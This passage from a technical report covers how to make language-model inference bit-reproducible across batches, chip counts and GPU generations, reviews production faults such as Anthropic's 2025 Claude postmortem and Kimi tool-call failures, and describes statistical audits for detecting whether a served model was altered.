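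*BlockLock* keeps the prompts batched together and fixes the shape of the computation for a protected request. Rows, the simpler of its two modes, pads every prompt's row to the same width, a multiple of 64 tokens, so a longer prompt in the batch can't change the protected prompt's padding.

The other mode, Pack, puts all the prompts in one long line with the protected prompt at the end. Suppose the line has 384 places, the protected prompt has 192 tokens and its neighbour has 180, so 12 dummy tokens fill the gap. If the neighbour has only 150 tokens, 42 dummy tokens fill the gap and the protected prompt stays in the same place. After reading the prompts, Pack generates text only for the protected request.

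The researchers tested five models on three types of GPU, running each request ten times, batched with different requests each time. Both modes gave the same text and the same 20 highest logits every time. With ordinary padding, only 52.6% of pairs of runs had the same text. In vLLM, Rows increased the time by an average of 5.4% for one model and 6.9% for the other, in batches of four with 64 output tokens per request. Batch-invariant kernels add far more time than that, but padding can also cause larger slowdowns. In a PyTorch version, one group of code-editing requests took 43.5% longer than with ordinary padding.

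BlockLock's guarantee is also narrower. It holds only when the batch size stays fixed, so a result from a batch of four may not match one from a batch of eight. The tests didn't include mixture-of-experts models.

Standard kernels can give varying outputs even for a single request, which limits every method that relies on them. On an H100, the default attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library produced different texts when the researchers repeated one prompt on its own. In one case, a logit at step 280 fell by one BF16 increment, from 24.625 to 24.5, and a different token then had the highest logit. Both BlockLock and a CoRun-style setup failed until the researchers switched that routine off. An engineer should therefore repeat one request alone several times before trying to control the batch.

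### Checking fast output against a repeatable run

The server in *LLM-42* lets differences occur and then corrects them. It generates tokens quickly with ordinary kernels and a changing batch. It then checks the recent tokens by running them through the model again in one pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. The user receives only tokens that pass this check.

As in speculative decoding, the server keeps only the proposed tokens before the first mismatch and takes the next token from the check. If every token matches, the same pass also supplies one more token.

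The server also replaces the attention cache from the fast run with the one from the check, even when every token matched, so that no rounding errors from the fast run remain in the cache.

This is practical because most tokens match. The main choice is how many tokens to check at a time. Larger checks use the chip more efficiently, but a mismatch means recomputing more tokens. Checking 32 tokens at a time meant recomputing 6.8% of tokens, and checking 256 meant recomputing 46.4%. The server avoids most of this trade-off by checking short stretches from several requests in the same pass.

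The method is most useful when few requests need repeatable output, because the others skip the check. With 11 requests running, one of which needed repeatable output, the server using this method generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for ordinary SGLang and 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request needed repeatable output, the method was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

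### The same output on one chip or eight

Batch-invariant kernels don't help when an operator changes the number of chips that share each layer, because the chips' partial sums still combine in a different order. Zhang and colleagues solve this by arranging every sum as the same binary tree. For eight blocks of products, p₁ to p₈, the order is always

((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈)).

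One chip can do every addition in the tree. With two chips, each computes one of the large brackets, and the last addition combines their results. With four, each chip adds one pair of blocks. With eight, each holds a single block, and every addition combines values from different chips. The additions are grouped the same way in every case, so the rounding is the same.

Zhang and colleagues combined the trees with batch-invariant kernels and repeated their earlier experiment. The model now gave the same response to each problem across all combinations of batch size and chip count, and the leading probabilities matched too. The experiment used seeded sampling, so the result isn't limited to greedy decoding.

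The full method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary BF16 on four GPUs. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this, and the trees for another 5 to 30. Zhang and colleagues hadn't optimised their kernels, and their matrix multiplication ran at 63% of the speed of NVIDIA's, so the slowdown could shrink. They leave quantised models to future work.

Reinforcement learning provides a practical reason to accept the drawbacks of bit-identical outputs. A model often generates answers on several chips while the training software recomputes the probabilities with a different arrangement, and with ordinary kernels the two sets of probabilities disagree. Removing the disagreement raised a small Qwen3 model's score on school maths problems from 60% to 73% after training. Batch-invariant kernels alone reached 68%. This is one model on one task, so the size of the gain may not carry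 over.

### The same output on different generations of chip

Outputs are hardest to keep identical when the chip changes, because the matrix units of different generations round differently. One way around this is to make the differences so small that they rarely change a token, and the other is to avoid the matrix units.

LayerCast, the method Yuan and colleagues proposed, takes the first approach. It stores the weights in BF16, converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. The stored model stays small, but the chip must write a temporary FP32 copy of each matrix and read it back, so it moves as much weight data for each multiplication as a full FP32 model. The order of addition still depends on which kernel NVIDIA's library selects for the chip.

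Cooper and colleagues take the second approach with ReproFuse, which they released in September 2026. It reads BF16 weights and widens them to FP32 inside the kernel, so there is no temporary copy. Four rules fix the arithmetic:

1. The kernel uses only the chip's ordinary FP32 multiply-and-add instruction. IEEE 754 specifies every bit of its result, so correct chips must agree.
2. Nothing selects a kernel by timing. The shape of the matrices alone determines the settings.
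3. When the kernel splits a long sum, it always splits it at the same places and adds the parts from first to last.
4. The places where it splits don't depend on the batch size, for batches of up to 64 requests during generation.

With ReproFuse, all seven matrix multiplications from the comparison of the A100, L40S and H100 gave identical bits on the three GPUs, whereas none did with LayerCast.

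They then ran three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding and counted the problems on which at least two of the GPUs produced different text. With ordinary BF16, this happened on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, the share never exceeded 0.51% and was zero for seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With ReproFuse, the text differed on one problem across all 12, and the final answer to that problem was the same.

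That one failure came from attention, which ReproFuse doesn't control. Its guarantee covers only the linear layers, which multiply the activations by weight matrices and do most of the arithmetic. It also excludes normalisation, the rotary embeddings that encode each token's position, and the sampler that picks the token. On the H100, the attention kernel in the first layer gave slightly different results, and two tokens ended up exactly tied.

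The parts of the computation that ReproFuse doesn't cover usually caused some numerical difference on the H100. The gap between the two highest logits was bit-identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% in comparisons with the H100. ReproFuse therefore mostly produces the same greedy text across these three GPUs (level 2), but not identical logits (level 1) when one of them is the H100. All the tests used a single NVIDIA GPU at a time.

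LayerCast's 0.51% may not be good enough for long answers, because the risk grows with length. The earlier formula estimates the chance of a token flip as ρΔ/2, where Δ is the size of the rounding shift and ρ is the share of positions per unit of logit gap, which Cooper and colleagues measured at 0.06 to 0.17. If ρ is 0.1, the typical BF16 shift between GPUs, 0.063, gives a 0.3% chance of a flip per token and changes about 96% of 1,000-token answers. The typical LayerCast shift involving the H100, 0.000036, changes about 0.2% of 1,000-token answers but 5% of 30,000-token answers. Increasing precision tenfold cuts the number of changed tokens to a tenth, but no such increase brings it to zero.

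ReproFuse was 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. It also needed about 1 to 1.4 gibibytes less memory for the weights of the two larger models measured, partly because LayerCast's code had left the output layer in FP32. LayerCast is a slow method, however. Unlike an ordinary BF16 service, ReproFuse doesn't use the matrix units, so most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the H100. An operator who bought H100s for their matrix units would therefore lose much of the benefit.

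Different hardware can sometimes be made to produce bit-identical outputs with almost no loss of speed. Gu and colleagues' IsoMoE has an exact mode in which the GPU repeats the CPU's arithmetic. One CPU instruction has no GPU equivalent, but its input is a BF16 number with only 65,536 possible values, so the GPU looks up the result in a table. The exact mode ran at 0.97 to 1.02 times the speed of the fast mode, which was within the variation between runs. The GPU had spare time because it was usually waiting for the CPU.

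### The objection to deterministic output

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic outputs are the wrong goal, because a language model defines a probability distribution over answers and a single repeatable answer hides the rest of it. They report that tests with one greedy answer per prompt underestimate both what models can do and how often they fail. Rare harmful answers, for instance, appear only when testers sample many times and vary the prompts. They also warn that determinism makes an attack repeatable once someone has found it.

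They are right about testing. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the Qwen reasoning model scored about 11 points lower on AIME'24 with repeatable greedy decoding than it did on average with sampling.

But this objection applies to greedy decoding and to testing with a single sample, and fixed arithmetic requires neither. According to *LLM-42*, SGLang's deterministic mode can sample by adding a random number, determined by a seed, to each logit and choosing the token with the largest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this method chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability.

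In the four-word example, the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Suppose one seed gives the random numbers 0.3, 1.0, −0.2 and 0.5. Adding these to the logits gives 1.5, 1.9, −0.1 and 0, so the software picks "the". Another seed might give 0.6, −0.4, 0.1 and 1.1, and "all" would then have the highest total, 1.8. A tester can run a thousand seeds to see the range of answers, then rerun any of them exactly. An operator worried about repeatable attacks can draw a new seed for every request and record it for later investigation.

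Rounding noise would be a poor substitute for this sampling. If a model has a 1% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 99% chance of refusing, sampling would produce the harmful answer about once in a hundred attempts. Greedy decoding would almost never produce it, however often the hardware or batch changed, because the two logits differ by about 4.6 and a typical BF16 shift between GPUs is 0.063.

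Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise and accept that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. But they would prioritize a stable distribution of outputs (level 3), which is a sensible aim for most services and takes far fewer resources. Bit-identical output is worth the extra resources mainly when someone has to reproduce a particular answer or an engineer needs to know whether a difference came from the change under test or from the batch.

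## Infrastructure changes that altered behaviour in service

Changes to how a model runs can degrade its answers far more than rounding does. Since 2025, several developers have reported cases where the weights stayed the same but users received noticeably worse answers. The causes included a routing mistake, a compiler bug and badly formatted prompts.

### Three faults in Claude

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims to give users the same quality on all three. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some answers worse:

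| Change | Effect | Models | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs (from 5 August) | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured speed optimisation on TPU servers (from 25 August) | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given |
| New token-selection code on TPUs (from 25 or 26 August) | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given |

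In the first case, Anthropic had configured the servers for an upcoming feature, inputs of up to a million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why these servers handled short requests badly. The fault affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing (how the service spreads requests over its servers) sent many more short requests to these servers. The fault was much rarer on other companies' cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

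About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 users send ten requests each, and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong server. If the service routes each request independently, about 77 users get a bad answer, and nearly all of them get only one. If it sends all of a user's requests to the same server, about eight users get ten bad answers each. The average number of bad answers per user is the same, but those eight users would reasonably think the model had changed.

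The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and now tests for unexpected characters before each release.

### How the most likely token disappeared

The third fault is the most relevant to changes of number format. Claude samples each token at random from the most likely candidates, whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Each model runs across tens of TPU chips or more, so finding those candidates requires sorting numbers stored on different chips.

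In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The code computed probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32, so the XLA compiler, under its default settings, converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations that should have identified the same top token therefore ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones.

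Suppose, as a simplified example, that the most likely token has a probability of 0.4036. One operation finds the highest probability in BF16, which rounds it up to 0.4043. The next operation uses FP32 probabilities and keeps every token at or above that maximum. Since 0.4036 is less than 0.4043, it drops the most likely token, which it should always keep.

Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to remove the cause of the first bug, and took the workaround out. This exposed a second bug, which the workaround had happened to mask. To save time, the code used an approximate version of "top-k", an operation that finds the *k* most probable tokens. The approximation is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of those tokens, but on TPUs it sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

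The bug was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU.

Losing the top token is a much bigger change than a rounding difference. If the other tokens share its probability in proportion to their own, the total variation equals the lost token's probability. Unlike rounding, this fault therefore does the most harm when the model assigns one token nearly all the probability. In the four-word example, losing "all" gives a total variation of 0.44. If a model assigns a closing bracket in a line of code a probability of 0.98, losing the bracket produces a total variation of 0.98.

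Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to FP32. The corrected version may include a slightly different set of tokens near the probability threshold, which would slightly change the output distribution.

The JRC study might not count this fault as a change to the model. It classes different sampling methods as techniques that leave the underlying model unmodified, and this bug was in the sampling code. An investigator who asked only whether the model had changed could therefore conclude that it had not, even though users were getting broken answers.

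### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed tests, has engineers try the model, and deploys it to a small group first. These checks did not reveal the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be correct.

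A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on an average score. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less accurate than others, average accuracy would fall by only 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour, when 16% were affected. On a 500-question benchmark where the model usually scores 80%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so even the larger drop would be less than two standard deviations. An evaluation that doesn't go through the live routing system can't detect a routing fault, which is why Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

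Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random degradation. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

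User reports also helped Anthropic work out which models the token-selection bug might have affected. Anthropic first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5, then found complaints about Opus 3 that matched it. The company could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

### One open model, many providers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so customers can compare several services that supposedly run the same weights. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K2, publishes a test for making this comparison. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how the test sends a provider a fixed set of prompts and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. The test focuses on tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program such as a web search.

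The test mainly measures whether the model calls a tool on the same prompts as the official service does, and whether each call is valid, meaning that it follows the format declared for the tool.

Kimi K2's performance varied by provider, and customers had no easy way to check it, so Moonshot created the test (Moonshot AI, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). A low score doesn't show why a provider's service differs, so it can't prove, for example, that the provider has quantised the model.

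vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is more useful on causes, because it describes how an engineer ran the test's 4,000 requests on the vLLM engine and traced the failures one by one:

| Service | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, standard | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot, faster version | 1,301 | 1,301 |
| vLLM, before repairs | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

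(One passage in the post gives 971 valid calls after the repairs instead of 1,007.)

Moonshot's two services differed by 15 calls, about 1%. The first vLLM run fell short by 83%, which was far too much for rounding to explain. The engineer found three faults, all in the handling of text:

- The prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. For security reasons, vLLM passes only explicitly declared options to a model's prompt template, and Kimi's template had not declared the option that adds this marker.
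- vLLM converted empty messages from earlier in the conversation into a list structure. The template expected plain text and printed the list's brackets and labels into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's text, rejected any call whose identifier deviated from the official form. It expected something like "functions.search:2" and discarded the whole call when the model wrote "search:2".

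To locate the first fault, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the weights and arithmetic hadn't caused them.

After the repairs, 318 calls were still invalid, some because they named tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents the model from generating such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. The difference in valid calls therefore reflects the whole service, not just how it runs the model.

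The repaired service attempted slightly more calls than either of Moonshot's services. The precision (82%) and recall (85%) in the post imply that it made about 239 calls where the official service made none, and missed about 188 that the official service made. Ordinary sampling variation may account for some of this disagreement, but the post doesn't report how often two runs of the official service agree on each prompt, so it's unclear how much.

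Wrong decoding settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 in the model's reasoning mode. It then tested various providers and still found widespread differences. Moonshot recommends testing with long mathematics answers to detect quantisation losses and attention-cache bugs, which short benchmarks can miss, but it doesn't estimate how much of the difference between providers comes from quantisation.

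### Faults under load and on older chips

Some faults appear only on a busy server. In 2026, Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, investigated garbled text, repetition and rare characters in its GLM-5 models' output on coding tasks. According to SOURCE // NEWS's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a secondary account, engineers could not reproduce these problems in ordinary tests, only under simulated heavy load.

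Zhipu's service reads prompts on one group of machines and generates text on another. The first group writes the attention cache into the second group's memory. When a request ended early, the generating machine could reassign that request's memory to another request while the old data was still arriving, which could corrupt the new request's cache. In a second fault, computation could start before stored cache data had finished loading. Zhipu fixed both by making the machines wait for confirmation that the data was ready or the memory was free.

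The account gives inconsistent failure rates. It reports three to five failures per 10,000 requests in the simulation, but also a drop from just over 0.001%, or about one in 100,000, after the first fix. The description of the causes seems more reliable than either number.

Zhipu found that the share of drafted tokens the main model rejected during speculative decoding could reveal two faults. An unusually high share probably meant that the cache was corrupt and the text garbled, while a share near zero probably meant that the model was repeating itself. The service now stops a response if the share goes above or below set limits.

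Differences between chips can also affect a model's performance. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes an investigation into complaints about Codex, the company's coding tool. Evaluations on each type of hardware found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and an analysis of which users kept using Codex gave this some support. OpenAI removed the machines but did not report the size or cause of the loss, which could have come from a software fault on those machines or something else about how they ran the model.

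The same investigation found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike the model's usual ones, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline in Codex.

### Telling a fault from rounding variation

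The size of a change is the best clue to whether rounding or a fault caused it. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 and a Thai character a probability of one in a million. The gap between their logits is about 13.7, over 200 times the typical BF16 shift of 0.063 between GPUs mentioned earlier. Rounding would almost never close that gap, so a stray Thai character in an English answer strongly suggests a fault, while a switch from "the" to "that" does not.

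The direction of a change also helps distinguish a fault from rounding. Rounding hardly changes average accuracy, as Rane's test showed, while a fault usually makes performance worse, as it did for Kimi's tool calls. A small but consistent loss is harder to interpret, because quantisation can cause one even when the software works as intended.

Faults also tend to cluster by server, route, chip type or some feature of the prompt. Kimi's failures, for instance, were linked to empty messages and unfamiliar identifiers in the conversation history. But dependence on batch size or load is weak evidence of a fault by itself, because both also affect ordinary rounding. The model's token probabilities at the point where the output first changes are more informative. If a correct reference run gave one token a much higher probability than any other, and the service returned a different token under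 greedy decoding, rounding is a very unlikely cause.

Some declines in quality have causes outside the inference system. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short. In one evaluation, the new instruction lowered scores by 3%. Anthropic says its inference systems were unaffected. Comparing logits on identical inputs would not have revealed any of these causes, because the bug and the instruction changed the inputs and the effort level was a setting.

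An investigator should therefore compare the exact tokens that reach the model before looking for errors in the arithmetic. A difference in the tokens may be harmless. When OpenAI compared several months of Codex inputs, it found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions and concluded that they had no effect on performance.

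## Testing a changed deployment and judging whether the model was altered

An engineer can test a changed deployment in six steps:

1. Record the configuration of both deployments, including the exact tokens that reach the model.
2. Compare the decoded weights.
3. Compare the logits under teacher forcing (feeding both deployments the same fixed text), with everything else held the same.
4. If the logits differ, measure baseline variation, which is how much the original deployment differs from itself across its ordinary running conditions.
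5. Compare the effect of the change with that baseline.
6. Test capabilities, refusals and rare behaviour that could do serious harm.

If the weights and logits both match, the engineer can usually stop at step 3. A customer who sees only a service's output text has to rely on statistical tests instead.

### Recording the configuration

The record should cover the chip, weights, parallelism, software versions and batch sizes that Cankaya recommends logging, along with any cached or drafted tokens. Logging the batch size requires recording only one whole number per pass. If an engine processes new prompts and generates text for other requests in the same pass, the record should also include each request's stage and length.

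This list covers only the arithmetic. The engineer should add the sampling settings, the tokeniser and the prompt template, because a difference in any of them can look like a hardware effect.

The date in Llama 3.2's prompt template caused apparent divergence of up to 37.6% between GPUs. It also made runs with different random seeds look inconsistent, and it affected both the ordinary system and the reproducible one, so Cooper and colleagues fixed the date for all their reported experiments. Saving the input token numbers and comparing them first would catch this kind of mistake.

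### Comparing weights and logits

To compare the weights, the engineer converts both versions to FP32 and checks them tensor by tensor, as described for storage changes. If the weights differ, the logits will almost certainly differ too, and the engineer can go straight to measuring by how much.

If the weights match, the engineer should first run the original deployment twice under the same conditions. If the two outputs differ, either some condition is still varying or a kernel adds numbers in a random order. Comparing the deployment bit by bit with anything else is pointless until the engineer finds the cause.

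The comparison should cover several text lengths and batch sizes, and both prompt reading and generation, because the software may choose a different kernel for each. Storing every intermediate value would take too much space, so Cankaya suggests keeping a hash of one set of numbers late in the computation, such as the last layer's activations at the last token of a long text. Almost any earlier difference would change that hash.

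An operator can also spot-check live traffic by recomputing a random sample of recorded responses. If a share p of the records is wrong, the chance that a sample of k records includes at least one wrong one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of records contain errors, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one. This chance barely depends on the total amount of traffic, so a large service doesn't need a bigger sample than a small one.

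### Measuring baseline variation

The original deployment's logits may vary between identical requests as much as they differ from the changed deployment's, so a difference alone is not evidence that the model was altered. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities of the first output token. The values varied from request to request around a steady average.

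To measure this variation, an engineer can run the original deployment several times, under teacher forcing, on texts typical of the service. The runs should cover the batch sizes in the service's logs, prefix caching on and off, and every type of chip in use. The engineer computes the total variation distance between each pair of runs, then runs the changed deployment under the same conditions and measures its distance from the original.

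Suppose runs of the original deployment are at distances of 0.003 to 0.006 from one another. A changed deployment at a distance of 0.004 to 0.006 from those runs is within the baseline, and one at 0.05 is far outside it. By Felicio's ratio, a distance of 0.05 means about 5% of next-token choices changed.

A change can also have a small but consistent effect that checking these ranges can miss. Suppose a token's probability varies between 0.42 and 0.46 in the original deployment and between 0.41 and 0.45 in the changed one. Most runs of the changed version would fall within the original range, but the average has dropped from 0.44 to 0.43, so the engineer should compare averages as well.

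Chauvin and colleagues have a simple test for this. It sends one prompt N times to each of two services and averages the log probability of each token. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i, and there are n tokens, the difference between the services is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

The test then pools all 2N results, repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups, and recalculates S for each split. If few splits give an S as large as the original, the difference between the services is probably not due to chance.

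With only ten requests to each version and one output token per request, this test could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it is poorly suited to judging whether a change matters, because with enough requests it would also detect a consistent rounding difference caused by a new chip. An engineer should use a test like this to establish that two deployments differ, and total variation to measure by how much.

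Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) every hour for over four months. They flagged a change only if it was large compared with the endpoint's past variation, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of these involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The method can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure, and the providers they contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably meant a superficial change to the tokeniser.

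### Testing a service from its text alone

Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only sampled text. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same sampling settings, and checks whether both sets of responses could have come from the same distribution.

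The test measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose the trusted copy returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service returns "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two responses within each set match at two positions. Of the four pairs between the sets, two match at one position and two do not match at all, for an average of 0.5. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same distribution, the MMD would be zero on average. As before, random reshuffling shows whether a value is too large to be due to chance.

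This measure compares each position separately, so it can't detect every difference. Suppose one model answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, and another answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability. Each word is equally common at each position in both models, so the expected MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the measure works well on small samples, where more thorough measures may find no repeated responses.

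With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The test was much worse at distinguishing FP16 from FP32. Gao and colleagues suggest that the measure misses how these formats differ, but rounding may simply change the distribution too little to detect with 250 samples.

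In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. (The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.) Some failures were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the distance was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy, so a failed test is a reason to look for harm but doesn't show how much there is.

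Passing the test is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models. It warns that a pass doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three tests, including one based on MMD, and found that none reliably detected 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model.

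Newer tests are cheaper to run because they choose their prompts more carefully. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. They send each candidate prompt three times at temperature 0 and keep those that produce different first tokens. A small change in the weights usually makes one token clearly more likely, so the model then returns the same token every time.

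Hourly monitoring with this method would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, in tests on fine-tuned, pruned and deliberately disturbed models, it had a 90% chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one, compared with 61% for Model Equality Testing at the same cost and 50% for guessing. The method found eight lasting changes in 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

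Harmless rounding also has the most effect on near-ties, so this test needs careful calibration. A provider that switched on batch-invariant kernels would probably fail it, even with the same weights. The near-tied prompts give varying tokens partly because the batch varies, and with the new kernels greedy decoding would settle on one token.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. The audit uses five such questions and 250 requests, costs at most about five US cents for the four models priced, and combines the results into a single p-value. It had high detection rates when a service replaced one of 16 models with another. But changing a setting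 could also make the same model fail, and the test can't show whether a difference comes from the weights or something else, so it is better suited to detecting a swapped model than to judging a new chip.

### Agreement on individual answers

An operator who finds a difference still has to decide how much it matters. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two direct measures of a change in behaviour. Chance-adjusted probability agreement (CAPA) compares two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

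CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. It then averages these sums over all the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(m − 1),

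where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option and m is the number of options. If the probabilities aren't available, a simpler version counts each model's chosen answer as having probability 1.

In the earlier example, the original gets questions 1 to 70 right and the changed version gets questions 31 to 100 right. They agree only on the 40 questions they both get right, so c_obs is 0.40. With four options per question, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52, and CAPA is (0.40 − 0.52) / 0.48 = −0.25. The two models have equal scores but agree less often than independent models would. If they had agreed on 95 of the 100 answers, CAPA would be about 0.90.

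The version that uses probabilities has a serious problem here because it can give two identical models a score of 0, the score for two independent models. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of the three others 0.1, on every question. When an engineer compares it with an exact copy, c_obs is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. This equals c_exp, so CAPA is 0. CAPA reaches 1 only if both models are completely certain of the same answers.

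Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating an altered model as distinct if its CAPA score against the original falls below a fixed threshold, but even an exact copy could score below that threshold. The engineer can avoid this by either comparing the score with the one the original gets against itself or using the simpler version of CAPA, which gives an exact copy a score of 1 as long as it chooses the same answers.

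### Distance between capability profiles

The second measure compares broad abilities. A capability profile gives a model's level in each of four cognitive domains, based on how often it succeeds at tasks of increasing difficulty. The distance between the original profile Cₒ and the altered profile Cₐ is the sum of the absolute differences:

d = Σᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|.

If the levels go from (4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5) to (4.0, 3.5, 2.6, 2.4), the distance is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the sum of the differences rather than the largest one because the sum adds up across successive changes, provided that no later change reverses an earlier one. Ten successive losses of 0.1 therefore give a distance of 1.0 from the original.

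Measurement errors also add up, because absolute differences can't cancel. If each level has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, two measurements of an unchanged model would be about 0.45 apart on average, nearly as far as the altered model in the example. A threshold for profiles therefore also needs a baseline.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles to CAPA because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, and covering that range would take too many to be practical. Profiles also predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and regulators could reuse the results obtained when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

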